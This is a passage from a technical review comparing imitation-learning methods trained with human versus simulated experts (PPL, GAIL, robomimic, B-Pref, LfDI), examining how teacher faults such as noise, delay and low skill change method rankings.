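The human experts were five university students with driving licences and experience of video games. Each interactive method trained for 10,000 steps. Behaviour cloning and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) learned from 20,000 steps of uninterrupted expert driving. GAIL trains a policy until a second network can hardly distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. IWR, EIL and HACO are human-gated methods that, like PVP, learn from interventions.

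| Method | Who decides when the expert acts | Success with people | Success with the neural expert | Expert steps, people | Expert steps, neural | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | Expert | 0.76 | 0.81 | 2,900 | 1,800 | 1.6 |
| PVP | Expert | 0.46 | 0.56 | 4,900 | 2,500 | 2.0 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Learner | 0.45 | 0.49 | 3,200 | 2,900 | 1.1 |
| EnsembleDAgger | Learner | 0.36 | 0.41 | 3,800 | 3,200 | 1.2 |
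| IWR | Expert | 0.23 | 0.33 | 5,200 | 2,700 | 1.9 |
| GAIL | – | 0.14 | 0.34 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1.0 |
| HACO | Expert | 0.11 | 0.36 | 6,300 | 2,600 | 2.4 |
| EIL | Expert | 0.01 | 0.11 | 6,900 | 3,900 | 1.8 |
| Behaviour cloning | – | 0.00 | 0.12 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1.0 |
| The expert itself | – | 0.95 | 0.83 | – | – | – |

In the main comparison with the neural expert, PPL stopped after 6,000 steps, with 1,200 expert steps and a success rate of 0.80. The table instead uses the 10,000-step run from the ablations so that both of PPL's figures come from runs of the same length.

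Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree. For n methods it is

1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a method's two positions. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between the two success columns, IWR and HACO each move two places, and EIL and behaviour cloning each move one. The sum of squares is 10, and the correlation is 1 − 60/720 = 0.92.

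That number looks impressive partly because PPL was far ahead with both teachers, and EIL and behaviour cloning were far behind. Comparing the methods in pairs is more informative. Four of the 36 pairs changed order between the two teachers, and the methods in each of those four had been within 0.03 of each other with the neural expert. Every pair at least 0.05 apart kept its order.

### Better drivers and worse learners

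Although the people drove better than the neural expert, every method had a lower success rate when it learned from people. PPL's learner came within 0.02 of the neural expert's success rate but fell 0.19 short of the people's.

Behaviour cloning gives the clearest comparison between human and simulated experts because its training involves no takeovers. Both cloned policies learned from 20,000 steps of driving. The one that copied people covered an average of 16% of the route and never finished, while the one that copied the network covered 46%. Something about the actions themselves must therefore have made human driving harder to copy, but the experiment doesn't show whether it was inconsistency, the gamepad, or information on the screen that the learner lacked.

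The decline is less uniform by other measures. PVP, IWR and EIL all earned a higher average reward per drive after learning from people, even though they reached the destination less often. IWR's average rose from 217 to 247. Ranking the nine methods by reward instead of success also gives a correlation of 0.92, but IWR overtakes ThriftyDAgger when people teach.

HACO fell the most, from 0.36 to 0.11, which is odd because Li and colleagues developed it with human supervisors. Its five runs with the neural expert had a high standard deviation (0.15), so some of the fall may be due to chance.

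### How much the experts had to do

The effort figures changed much more than the ranking by success when people replaced the network. The four human-gated baselines used 1.8 to 2.4 times as many expert steps with people as with the network, while the two robot-gated methods used only 1.1 to 1.2 times as many. This makes sense because a robot-gated learner calls for help by its own criteria, so a person's readiness to step in has less influence on the total.

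PVP, HACO and IWR all used fewer expert steps than either robot-gated method when the expert was a neural network, but more when the experts were people. The neural results alone would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about which family of methods needs less from the expert. Across the seven interactive methods, the correlation between rankings with neural and human experts was just 0.43 for expert steps, compared with 0.96 for success.

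PPL used the fewest expert steps with both the neural expert and people, but the size of its advantage differed. Compared with ThriftyDAgger, it saved 38% of expert steps with the neural expert and 9% with people. Compared with PVP, it saved 28% with the neural expert and 41% with people. A paper that reported only the neural-expert results could have correctly ranked PPL first but misstated how many steps it saves with people.

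### What else differed between the two sets of runs

The comparison does not isolate the effect of a human teacher. The neural expert followed its crash-prediction rule, while participants could also take over because they disliked how the car drove. Cai and colleagues told them to prioritise finishing safely, then to guide the car towards their own driving preferences. Each participant also began by driving one or two episodes entirely by hand to build confidence, which would add to the human step count under any method.

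In one filmed session, a person trained a PPL learner for 10,000 steps with about 1,800 steps of correction. That equals the neural expert's average and is well below the human average of 2,900, which suggests that people can vary a lot in how much they correct. With five participants, one or two who tended to keep control could raise the average considerably.

In other respects the experiment was an easy test for the neural expert, because the participants and the program responded to the same cue, the predicted path. People who had to judge the danger from the road alone might have intervened at quite different moments, and the ranking might have changed more.

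The human results also cover only one task, driving in MetaDrive. Cai and colleagues tested seven of the methods on wiping a board and placing a ring as well, using neural experts for both. In MetaDrive, the rank correlation between these seven methods' results with human and neural experts is 0.82. With neural experts only, the correlation is 0.54 between driving and wiping, and 0.61 between driving and placing the ring. EIL, for example, was last in driving but third in wiping. Seven methods with several near-ties are too few to support fine distinctions, but the choice of task seems to have mattered at least as much here as the choice of teacher.

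Comparing results from separate papers could not replace such a paired test. In the AIM experiments, Cai and colleagues used a neural expert of almost the same quality as the one in the PPL experiments. Yet behaviour cloning in MetaDrive reached 0.33 from 2,000 steps in the AIM experiments and only 0.12 from 20,000 steps in the PPL experiments. This gap is larger than the one between results with human and neural experts within the PPL study.

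### Labelling a robot's mistakes from a video

Laskey and colleagues found a problem with human experts that a simulated expert had not revealed. In their grid worlds, DAgger's labelling and plain demonstration, in which the expert controls the robot, did equally well with deep decision trees. This was still true when Laskey and colleagues replaced the expert's label with a random one 30% of the time. Both methods needed more data but still reached the expert's level, since random errors average out.

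Then ten students taught a real robot arm to push one object at least 10 cm clear of three others. The learner was a deep network that received an image from an overhead camera. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a gamepad, followed by 40 more demonstrations and 40 rounds of labelling, in an order that varied between students. To label, they watched the robot's attempt at half speed and used a mouse to show how it should have moved. Each student's data trained two policies, one on all 60 demonstrations and the other on the first 20 demonstrations and the 40 rounds of labelling. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those that included labelling about 40%.

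Laskey and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that a poor learner gets into awkward positions, from which the robot has to back up or change direction sharply, and those movements are harder to learn. The second is that people label badly when they can't feel the result. To check the second, they had five of the students control the robot and then label the same attempts with the mouse. The correlation between a student's controls and labels was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extending the arm, so the labels often differed from what the student had just done.

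The evidence for harder positions is weaker. On held-out recordings, the policies trained with labelling missed the student's action by 3.4 mm on average, compared with 2.1 mm for those trained with plain demonstration. The standard errors are 1.0 and 0.2 mm, so if the two groups are independent, the difference is about 1.3 times its standard error. Each method's held-out recordings also used its own kind of label, so the larger error could come from inconsistent labels as easily as from difficult positions.

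A simulation can reproduce the problem of harder positions without a human. In another test, Laskey and colleagues programmed an ideal expert to steer a moving point towards a target. In one corner of the map, the point was four times heavier and needed different control. Demonstrations never entered that corner, and a linear learner trained on them matched the expert. DAgger's early attempts did enter it, and the same learner failed because it tried to fit both regions with one rule. This simulation doesn't reproduce the labelling problem, because its expert gives the same answer whether or not it is in control. To program that human difficulty, an experimenter would have to know about it beforehand.

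No simulated expert taught the robot arm, so this is not a strictly paired result. The switch from a grid to camera images could partly explain why a tie became a 20-point lead. It is harder to explain the mismatch between the students' two sets of answers by that switch.

### Rewards that suit one source of demonstrations

The remaining comparisons use recorded demonstrations, so no expert takes over from a learner. They can show how an expert's actions affect the results, but not how the timing of a takeover does.

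Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents to compare versions of adversarial imitation methods such as GAIL. In these methods, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a piece of behaviour came from the expert. The learner then trains by reinforcement learning, with a reward calculated from D. Two common reward formulas are −ln(1 − D), from GAIL, and ln D − ln(1 − D), from the later method AIRL.

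| Discriminator's estimate D | GAIL reward | AIRL reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 4.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.60 |

The GAIL and AIRL formulas give similar rewards for behaviour that looks like the expert's. For behaviour that clearly does not, GAIL's reward is close to zero, while AIRL's is strongly negative.

Orsini and colleagues used demonstrations from both humans and a reinforcement-learning policy for two tasks, in which a simulated five-fingered hand opens a door or hammers a nail. AIRL's reward worked best with the policy's demonstrations, and GAIL's with the human ones. Showing the discriminator the expert's actions as well as the states usually helped with the policy's demonstrations, but with human ones it was better to leave the actions out. Human demonstrations also worked better with a smaller discriminator and stronger measures against overfitting.

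Their explanation is that the learner could not reproduce the people's behaviour exactly, because the people decided for themselves when a task was finished and some took longer than the 200 steps the learner always had. A reward that heavily penalises every departure from that behaviour may therefore have made training worse. GAIL's reward corresponds to a measure of mismatch that has an upper limit, and AIRL's to one that has none.

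If that is right, part of the effect comes from the recording procedure, and GAIL's reward might also work better with demonstrations from a machine expert that could end its own episodes. Orsini and colleagues suspect that some of the human hammering demonstrations failed, and they are wary of generalising from two tasks. But they conclude that artificial demonstrations are a poor proxy for human ones, and that testing only on artificial ones may produce algorithms that perform poorly on human demonstrations.

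### Robomimic and the quality of the data

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the robomimic collection and used it to compare six methods. The relative ranking of two of them, BC-RNN and BCQ, reversed when the source of the data changed. BC-RNN is behaviour cloning with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of recent observations. BCQ is an offline reinforcement-learning method that learns from fixed recordings marked with success or failure and tries to choose the best of the actions they contain.

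The table gives success rates for moving a drink can from one bin to another. The step counts for the human recordings are estimates from their average length.

| Source of the recordings | Recordings | Steps | BCQ (%) | BC-RNN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning policies | 3,900 | 585,000 | 75.3 | 68.7 |
| One experienced operator | 200 | 23,000 | 88.7 | 100 |
| Six operators of mixed skill | 300 | 63,000 | 62.7 | 100 |
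| The two least experienced operators | 100 | 30,000 | 29.3 | 92.0 |

For all six methods, the ranking on machine data has a correlation of only 0.26 with the ranking on data from the six operators.

The machine recordings were also much worse than the human ones, so this difference may not be due only to whether a machine or a person made them. Mandlekar and colleagues saved 13 versions of a policy while it was learning and recorded 300 attempts by each. Most versions never succeeded, and only the last few reached success rates of about 70–80%. BCQ is meant for such a mixture of good and bad attempts. It also had about nine times as many steps to learn from as it had from the six operators.

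Another test partly separates the effect of the demonstrations' quality from that of their source. An experienced operator recorded two attempts from each of 100 starting positions, succeeding in one and deliberately throwing the can out of the workspace in the other. BCQ succeeded 44.7% of the time, against 70.0% for BC-RNN, even though BC-RNN had no information about which attempts were good. Mixed quality alone is therefore not enough to put BCQ ahead.

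The study did not include the opposite test, which would train BCQ and BC-RNN on a few hundred recordings from the best machine policy alone. If BC-RNN outperformed BCQ there too, the reversal would more likely be due to the quality and amount of data than to whether a human or a machine produced it. The opposite result would be stronger evidence that the source mattered.

Memory may also help more with human teachers. Adding it to behaviour cloning raised success on the can task by 4 percentage points with machine data and by 14 with data from the six operators. With the single experienced operator the gain was 4.7 points, but ordinary cloning already succeeded 95.3% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. Memory helped most in a two-armed task, raising success from 17.3% to 71.3%. That task was one of three, out of five simulated tasks, that had no machine data because the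 reinforcement-learning algorithm couldn't solve them. A study limited to machine experts would therefore have missed the tasks where memory seems to matter most.

### A lunar lander with joysticks

*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that people often settle for acceptable behaviour instead of the best possible. Its method, MinSubFI, calculates how far the learner is from beating a demonstration on several measures at once, such as distance from the landing pad and speed of rotation, and trains the learner to close that gap rather than copy the demonstration.

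They tested it on a game in which the player lands a spacecraft, first with 100 demonstrations from a deliberately mediocre policy and then with demonstrations from non-expert players using joysticks. The scores below are average returns.

| | Machine demonstrations | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all the demonstrations | 112 | 173 |
| Behaviour cloning | 164 | −75 |
| GAIL | 256 | −254 |
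| MinSubFI (main online version) | 268 | 193 |

The human experts again performed better than the simulated expert, but the learners again did worse when they learned from the humans. With the simulated expert's demonstrations, GAIL scored 12 points below MinSubFI. With the human demonstrations, it scored 447 points below MinSubFI and fell behind behaviour cloning.

Correctly predicting the winner would have been little help to someone who had chosen GAIL because it was simple and nearly as good. However, Shah and colleagues used a version of the game with continuous controls for the human test, so both the teacher and the task changed. Each average also comes from only three training runs. GAIL's collapse is far too large to be due to chance, but there is no way to tell how much of it the new controls caused.

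### Newer comparisons

Zhang, Mattson and Brown (2026), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used the same task for simulated and human experts. Two simulated robots attached to a ball must carry it along a narrow corridor without touching the walls. The expert controls one robot at a time while the other follows its current learned policy. The demonstrations are used to train a cloned policy, and the robots then improve by reinforcement learning with a known reward. During this practice, the paper's method, IBMARL, keeps using the cloned policy to propose actions and chooses whether to take them using networks that estimate future reward. The two baselines learn from the stored demonstrations instead. RLfD replays them during practice, while RFT adds a cloning loss that fades over time.

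In one experiment the expert was a script, and in the other it was one of the authors using a gamepad. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Method | Final return, scripted expert | Final return, human expert |
|---|---|---|
| IBMARL | −68.9 ± 0.7 | −87.7 ± 3.2 |
| RLfD | −85.9 ± 8.1 | −132.9 ± 26.6 |
| RFT | −111.2 ± 4.9 | −109.4 ± 6.8 |

The paper describes the methods as ranking in the same order with both experts. The same method wins with both, but RLfD and RFT change places in final return. With human demonstrations, the gap between them is smaller than its standard error, so the results are better evidence that RLfD lost its lead than that RFT gained one. The human demonstrations were also poor, with only 13 of 24 attempts reaching the goal, even though the person had twice as many attempts as the script.

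The researchers kept all the settings unchanged when they switched to human demonstrations. This is a sensible control, but it could disadvantage a method whose settings happened to suit the script. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, found that in 92% of combinations of algorithm and dataset, performance varied more between settings than between random seeds. Tuning often changed which algorithm looked best. Experiments with human demonstrations will tend to reuse settings chosen with a simulated expert, because few researchers can practically tune with people.

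*Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) compared its method with behaviour cloning using both simulated and human experts. The method did better with demonstrations from reinforcement-learning policies. It also did better with human demonstrations of a block-stacking task, succeeding 60% of the time compared with 45% for behaviour cloning.

Human demonstrations are sometimes less variable than simulated ones. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), a human operator's performance varied less between attempts than a trained policy's, except in a foraging mission. When the mission was to stand still, the operator gave every robot the "stop" behaviour from the beginning. Controls that offer ready-made behaviours may remove much of the variation that a joystick introduces.

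Omi and colleagues also made the broadest comparison of data sources. They trained ten algorithms on 57 continuous-control datasets, grouped by origin: people, reinforcement-learning policies, scripts or planners, cloned policies, and a mixture of planners and reinforcement learning. To compare rankings between groups, they used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reverse order. It averaged only about 0.17 between the five groups, whereas for the PPL experiment it would be (32 − 4)/36 = 0.78.

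Rankings agreed poorly between different kinds of machine data, as they did between machine and human data. Rankings from randomly chosen groups of datasets, with the same group sizes, agreed better (about 0.26). Results with a scripted expert may therefore predict results with a neural expert no better than either predicts results with people.

But the groups also contain different tasks. The algorithm that did best on scripted data also did best on the point-maze tasks, the best on cloned data was also the best on the robot-hand tasks, and the best on human data was also the best on the kitchen tasks. Because the source of the data overlaps with the type of task, the low agreement doesn't measure the effect of the teacher alone. The PPL results from three tasks suggest the same.

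### Why some rankings held

A clear lead with a simulated expert does not always hold with human experts, although the PPL results might suggest that it does. On robomimic's can task, BCQ led a hierarchical form of behaviour cloning by 35 points with machine-generated data but trailed it by 29 with data from the six operators. In the lunar lander, GAIL led behaviour cloning by 92 with the simulated expert but trailed it by 179 with human experts. More than the teacher differed in those studies, but the same would be true of most moves from a simulated experiment to a real application.

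A better guide is whether one of the methods depends on something that the simulated source provides and people do not. DAgger-style labelling needs an expert who chooses actions as well from a video as at the controls. AIRL's reward suits demonstrations that the learner can match closely. BCQ had many varied attempts from a policy in training. Each method lost its advantage or fell behind when the human data lacked the property it relied on. The interactive methods in the PPL study all learned from short corrections by experts who watched the same predicted path, so a change of teacher was less likely to affect only one of them. This explanation was proposed after the results were known, though, and nobody has used it to predict a reversal.

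In the four studies where the same method won with simulated and human experts (PPL, MinSubFI, IBMARL and the retrieval method), that method was the researchers' own new one. The studies by Laskey, Orsini, Mandlekar, Omi and their colleagues mainly compared existing methods, and all found that the source of the data could change which choice was best. Researchers who propose a method have more reason to publish a human experiment that confirms its lead than one that reverses it.

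Such selection would not explain the order of the losing methods, because Cai and colleagues had little stake in whether IWR beat HACO or ThriftyDAgger beat EnsembleDAgger. Among the six interactive baselines in the PPL study, the rank correlation between results with human experts and results with neural experts is still 0.94. This is better evidence for the ranking claim than PPL's own win, though it comes from five drivers in one simulator.

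## Simulated experts with deliberate faults

Researchers can program human-like faults into a simulated expert, making it a compromise between a steady neural expert and a real person. They can then set the size of each fault, repeat it exactly and measure its effect on the learner.

Bignold and colleagues list seven properties of human advice that a program could imitate: accuracy, availability, knowledge, delay, a leaning towards praise or blame, preconceptions about the task, and goals that drift. They suggest a way to program each one, but their own experiment varies only accuracy and availability. The table gives the main faults that researchers have programmed.

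| Fault | How the program produces it | What it represents in a person |
|---|---|---|
| Random wrong answers | It replaces the right answer at a fixed rate | Slips |
| Limited availability | It answers only with a set probability at each step | Attention to other work |
| Limited knowledge | It answers only in part of the environment | Partial experience |
| Low skill | A partly trained or otherwise weak policy acts as the expert | A mediocre operator |
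| Short-sighted judgement | It gives the end of a clip more weight than the start | Poor memory |
| Skipped answers | It gives no answer when neither clip is any good | Refusal to choose |
| Delay | It takes over only after errors have accumulated | Distraction or patience |

### Why random errors are mild

Suppose a task has five possible actions, and 30% of the time the program replaces the expert's label with one drawn uniformly from all five. The draw itself picks the right action one time in five, so the right label appears with probability

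1 − 0.3 + 0.3/5 = 0.76

and each wrong action appears with probability 0.06. A learner that copies the most frequent label will usually be right. With 11 labels for the same state, the right action has an outright majority about 97% of the time. For k actions and a replacement rate of ε, the right action leads each wrong one by

(1 − ε + ε/k) − ε/k = 1 − ε

so enough data will recover it at any rate below 100%. This is why random labels did so little harm in the grid worlds of Laskey and colleagues.

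A second expert is also right 76% of the time, but it gives the same wrong action every time in the other 24% of states. Unlike the first expert, it can't teach the task, because more labels only reinforce the mistakes. If the states with wrong labels are scattered at random, a route through ten states has a 6% chance (0.76¹⁰) of avoiding all of them.

Random labels harm learning more when actions are continuous and the learner minimises squared error. Suppose the right steering value for a bend is 0.6, and the program replaces 30% of labels with a uniform draw between −1 and 1. The draws average zero, so the average label is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the learner will understeer on every bend, however much data it has. Noise added evenly around the right value would average out. Readers therefore can't tell from a noise rate alone whether the noise biases the learner.

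### Set levels of accuracy and availability

Bignold and colleagues had their 36 simulated advisers judge the learner's last action, adding 1 to its reward for approval and subtracting 1 for disapproval. If an adviser is right with probability p, a good action receives an average bonus of

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

which is +0.2 at 60% accuracy and −0.2 at 40%. Performance fell most when accuracy dropped to 40%, the first level they tested at which the advice points the wrong way on average. Availability mattered less. A little accurate advice helped a great deal, and further advice added less and less.

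For their companion paper, Bignold and colleagues took "realistic" levels from a human trial and halved them for a "pessimistic" adviser. Their 2020 paper, *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, reports the trial. Twenty students with no experience of machine learning were told the best strategy for the underpowered car, then had about half a second per step to give advice. Ten recommended the next action, and the other ten evaluated the previous one.

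| Adviser | Action advice: accuracy (%) | Action advice: availability (%) | Judgements: accuracy (%) | Judgements: availability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Realistic | 94.9 | 47.3 | 48.5 | 26.9 |
| Pessimistic | 47.4 | 23.7 | 24.2 | 13.4 |

Halving accuracy makes little sense for a yes-or-no judgement. A coin toss would be right half the time, and if an adviser is right only 24% of the time, reversing its answers makes them right 76% of the time. Neither learner that received these judgements solved the task, but we can learn little from this about careless human teachers.

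The human accuracy of 48.5% seems low for people who knew the best strategy. The trial's explanation is that they answered late. A judgement that arrives one step late applies to the learner's next action, which may be different. Late action advice is usually still correct, because neighbouring states mostly share the same best action. Errors in action advice clustered in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes. The simulated adviser makes errors at the same rate everywhere, so it replaces a repeated human error with random errors, which are milder. It also lacks the students' bias towards approval, which made up 66% of their judgements.

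Some of Bignold and colleagues' learners stored advice and reused it. The adviser never gave advice twice for the same state, so a random error became permanent. With the 95% accurate adviser, a learner that always followed stored advice improved quickly at first, but the accumulated wrong advice eventually stopped the car from building enough momentum. Another learner followed stored advice 80% of the time at first and less often in each later episode, and overcame the errors. The harm from a 5% error rate therefore depended on how the learner used the advice.

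Bignold and colleagues limited an adviser's knowledge by letting it give advice only on the left-hand slope of the valley, or only at the bottom. In a driving task, they gave it rules for avoiding obstacles but none for speed, although the reward favoured both. Such an adviser is wrong in the same situations every time, which is closer to how a person with partial experience would make mistakes.

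### Experts with too little skill

A weak policy also tends to repeat its errors, because its average action in a given state stays the same. Peng and colleagues tested EGPO with two partly trained experts. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) presents TS2C, a method designed for such experts.

Their example is a car stuck behind a slow vehicle. The learner wants to overtake, while a cautious expert would stay behind. If the expert takes over whenever the two actions differ, the learner can never complete the manoeuvre. Under TS2C's rule, the expert takes over only if

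V(s) − Q(s, a) > ε

Here V(s) is the expected total reward if the expert drives from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected total if the learner first takes action a and the expert drives afterwards. The rule averages Q over the actions the learner might choose.

Xue and colleagues prove that, while the learner and expert share control, their expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most (1 − β)ε/(1 − γ), where β is a weighted intervention rate and γ discounts later rewards. For a rule that compares actions, the limit on the shortfall grows with 1/(1 − γ)², and a similar limit applies to how far the pair's reward can exceed the expert's. At γ = 0.99, 1/(1 − γ) is 100 and 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. TS2C has no such upper limit, and in tests its learners collected more reward than their imperfect experts.

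Unlike HG-DAgger, TS2C needs the task's reward to estimate Q and V. It also scores the learner's action by what the expert could do next, so an expert that cannot finish an overtaking manoeuvre may assign a low value to starting one and still prevent the learner from trying.

Some people can see that a robot is going wrong but could not control it well themselves. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) simulates such a person with two components. A policy, which may be poor, supplies the expert's actions, and a reference value function, which may be much better, scores the learner's actions. If the learner's action scores worse than the expert's by more than a margin δ, the expert intervenes with a probability of about 0.95.

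RLIF then assigns a reward of −1 to the step just before each intervention and 0 to all others, and trains the learner by reinforcement learning. The learner tries to avoid interventions instead of copying what the expert does during them. In Luo and colleagues' example, a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision. HG-DAgger would teach the car to brake hard, whereas RLIF can teach it to stay out of that situation. In simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks, RLIF did two to three times better on average than the best variant of DAgger, and its lead grew as the expert got worse. Luo and colleagues also used RLIF with a person supervising a real robot.

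Missing 5% of interventions barely simulates inattention. Each miss is independent, so the expert misses both of two consecutive bad steps only once in 400 times, while a person who looks away misses every step for several seconds. RLIF also depends on interventions following bad actions, and its value-based expert intervenes because an action is bad. In the pilot study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, however, the robot's last action before a takeover was on average no worse than its other actions.

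### Faulty judges of clips

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, gave researchers a standard set of faulty teachers for preference learning, where the teacher compares two clips of behaviour. The teacher first adds up the known reward r over the H steps of each clip,

R = γᴴ⁻¹r₁ + … + γr(H−1) + r(H)

where a γ below 1 gives earlier steps less weight. It then prefers clip i to clip j with probability

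exp(βRᵢ)/(exp(βRᵢ) + exp(βRⱼ))

The teacher chooses at random when β = 0 and always chooses the higher total when β is very large. At β = 1, it chooses correctly 88% of the time when the totals differ by 2, but only 52% when they differ by 0.1.

| Teacher | Departure from a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| Oracle | None |
| Stoc | Chooses with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of its answers at random |
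| Skip | Gives no answer if both totals are below a threshold |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | Uses γ = 0.9 |

The Myopic teacher is very forgetful. In a clip of 50 steps, the first step counts for 0.6% as much as the last.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. With a simulated four-legged robot, Skip and Equal were more useful than the Oracle. A simulated teacher that declines to choose between two similar or useless clips may therefore be better than one that always chooses.

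The earlier calculation assumed many labels for the same state, but a preference learner has a limited number of comparisons and may never see the same pair twice. Its network may therefore fit the wrong answers along with the right ones, which would explain the damage from 10% random reversals. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes the Stoc teacher, which errs mainly on close comparisons, from the Mistake teacher, which is just as likely to reverse an obvious comparison as a close one and so produces answers that no reward function can explain.

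Lee and colleagues applied one fault at a time to isolate its effect, and acknowledged that perhaps no single fault matches a real person. Researchers still use their simulated teachers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts five of the faults to a teacher that labels one clip at a time, and tests two fixed sets of values.

### Errors that depend on the question

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when a teacher's errors depend on the clips. They trained learners with *RIME* (2024), a method that detects and corrects wrong answers. The table shows average returns for two simulated bodies that have to walk or run, from five runs each, when 40% of the answers were wrong.

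| Answers the teacher gets wrong | Walker | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Any, at random | 120 | 309 |
| Mostly comparisons of similar clips | 360 | 270 |
| Comparisons of similar clips about which the learner is also unsure | 170 | 0 |

Errors in comparing similar clips often do little harm because the clips have about the same value. But when such errors also occurred where the learned reward was uncertain, the agent learned nothing on HalfCheetah. A human teacher can't know where the learner is uncertain, so this fault is realistic only if the same comparisons are hard for both teacher and learner.

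At a 10% error rate, learners did worse with these kinds of errors than with random ones in 20 of 24 comparisons. The gap exceeded the standard deviation of the random-error runs in only five of those 20, so the evidence at low error rates is weaker than the count suggests.

A second experiment replaced the programmed teacher with a small vision-language model, which compared images of a cart balancing a pole. The model got 46% of the comparisons wrong, mostly when the images looked alike. The learner still reached a return of −201, whereas with random errors at the same rate it reached only −2,237, so the error rate alone would have been a very poor predictor of how well the learner did.

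A method built for one kind of fault may also have little advantage against others. On HalfCheetah, RIME came first in only 6% of the settings that Li, Kethireddy and Das tested, even though the three other methods had no mechanism for handling wrong answers. A learner that improves on a benchmark with random errors may therefore be no better at handling human errors.

### Experts who step in late

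In human-gated learning, an expert can take over too late. This fault cannot occur when an expert only judges clips, although the expert can still give a wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues studied late takeovers with their summed-cost takeover rule, in which a higher threshold represents a longer delay.

HG-DAgger was trained on the simulated Humanoid with three equally sized sets of expert data, which differed only in the expert's average delay in taking over. The learner's reward was 4,165 with low delay, 3,714 with medium delay and 3,343 with high delay, a loss of about a fifth. Any useful variety that late takeovers added to the recorded recoveries did not make up for the missing examples of avoiding errors here.

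Their own method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), tries to infer what went wrong before the takeover. It works as follows:

1. After each takeover, the expert rates how late it was on a scale from 1 to 4. A 1 means that the learner had made a minor mistake, and a 4 means that it had crashed or that the expert could no longer prevent a crash.
2. The program compares stretches of driving that ended in a takeover with stretches that did not. It labels the first kind as more costly, provided that its delay rating is at least as high as the other's.
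3. A network learns a cost for every state and action from these comparisons, using the same kind of probability formula as B-Pref.
4. The program also adds random changes to the expert's recorded actions, and trains the network to give each altered action a cost equal to the size of the change.
5. The learner trains to copy the expert where the expert acted, and to choose low-cost actions everywhere.

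The condition in step 2 follows from the model of delay. A stretch that triggered a takeover at level 3 must have accumulated more than 3 units of error, while one that passed without a takeover at level 2 must have accumulated less than 2. If the takeover had happened at level 2 and the other stretch had passed at level 3, either could have been worse, so the program would not compare them.

Zhu and colleagues tested LfDI with people supervising a simulated car, but do not report how many took part. A drive ends if the car crashes, leaves the road or enters the wrong side of it.

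| Task | HG-DAgger: share terminated | LfDI: share terminated | HG-DAgger: progress | LfDI: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.85 | 0.34 | 510 units of distance | 928 units of distance |
| Roundabout | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.61 completed | 0.72 completed |
| Intersection | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.52 completed | 0.51 completed |

The advantage was largest on the highway, where LfDI had more than 2,200 interventions to learn from. At the intersection, other cars often crashed and blocked the road, which limited how many drives any method could complete.

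Part of the highway result comes from additional data. LfDI also used drives without a supervisor, in which the program gave every termination a rating of 4. Without those drives, its termination rate was 0.50, which is a fairer figure to compare with HG-DAgger's 0.85. The people's ratings also helped, since the rate rose from 0.34 to 0.58 when the researchers replaced them with the delay levels they had asked people to aim for.

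The human-gated method EIL treats the states shortly before a takeover as bad and most others as good. When human supervisors took over late, all of its highway drives were terminated. Using the timing of takeovers without allowing for delay was therefore worse than ignoring it, as HG-DAgger does.

On Humanoid, with 150 interventions and high delay, LfDI scored 3,863 and HG-DAgger scored 3,344. In this experiment, the program had access to the exact amount of error the expert had tolerated, whereas a person can only estimate it afterwards.

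The simulated delay also reproduces only part of human delay. The simulated expert takes over as soon as one error exceeds the threshold, and then acts perfectly. A distracted driver can miss a large error as easily as a small one, and may steer badly just after grabbing the wheel. The Humanoid result therefore measures the harm from tolerating small errors, which is only part of the harm from inattention. A more realistic simulation could start each takeover several steps after the threshold is exceeded and make the first few corrections less accurate.

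### Choosing the faults and their sizes

A fault model contains only the faults its author thought of. Laskey and colleagues' random labels, for example, did not reveal their students' trouble with labelling from video. The simulated experts described here that supply corrective actions also omit corrections based on personal taste and conflicts between people who solve a task in different ways. Bignold and colleagues suggest a way to give an adviser a preference for one of several equally good routes, but they did not test it.

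Trying every combination of faults is impractical even in simulation. Six levels for each of Bignold and colleagues' seven properties would give 279,936 advisers, and testing each one 100 times would take about 28 million runs. Researchers have to decide which combinations are plausible, and they need measurements of people to do that.

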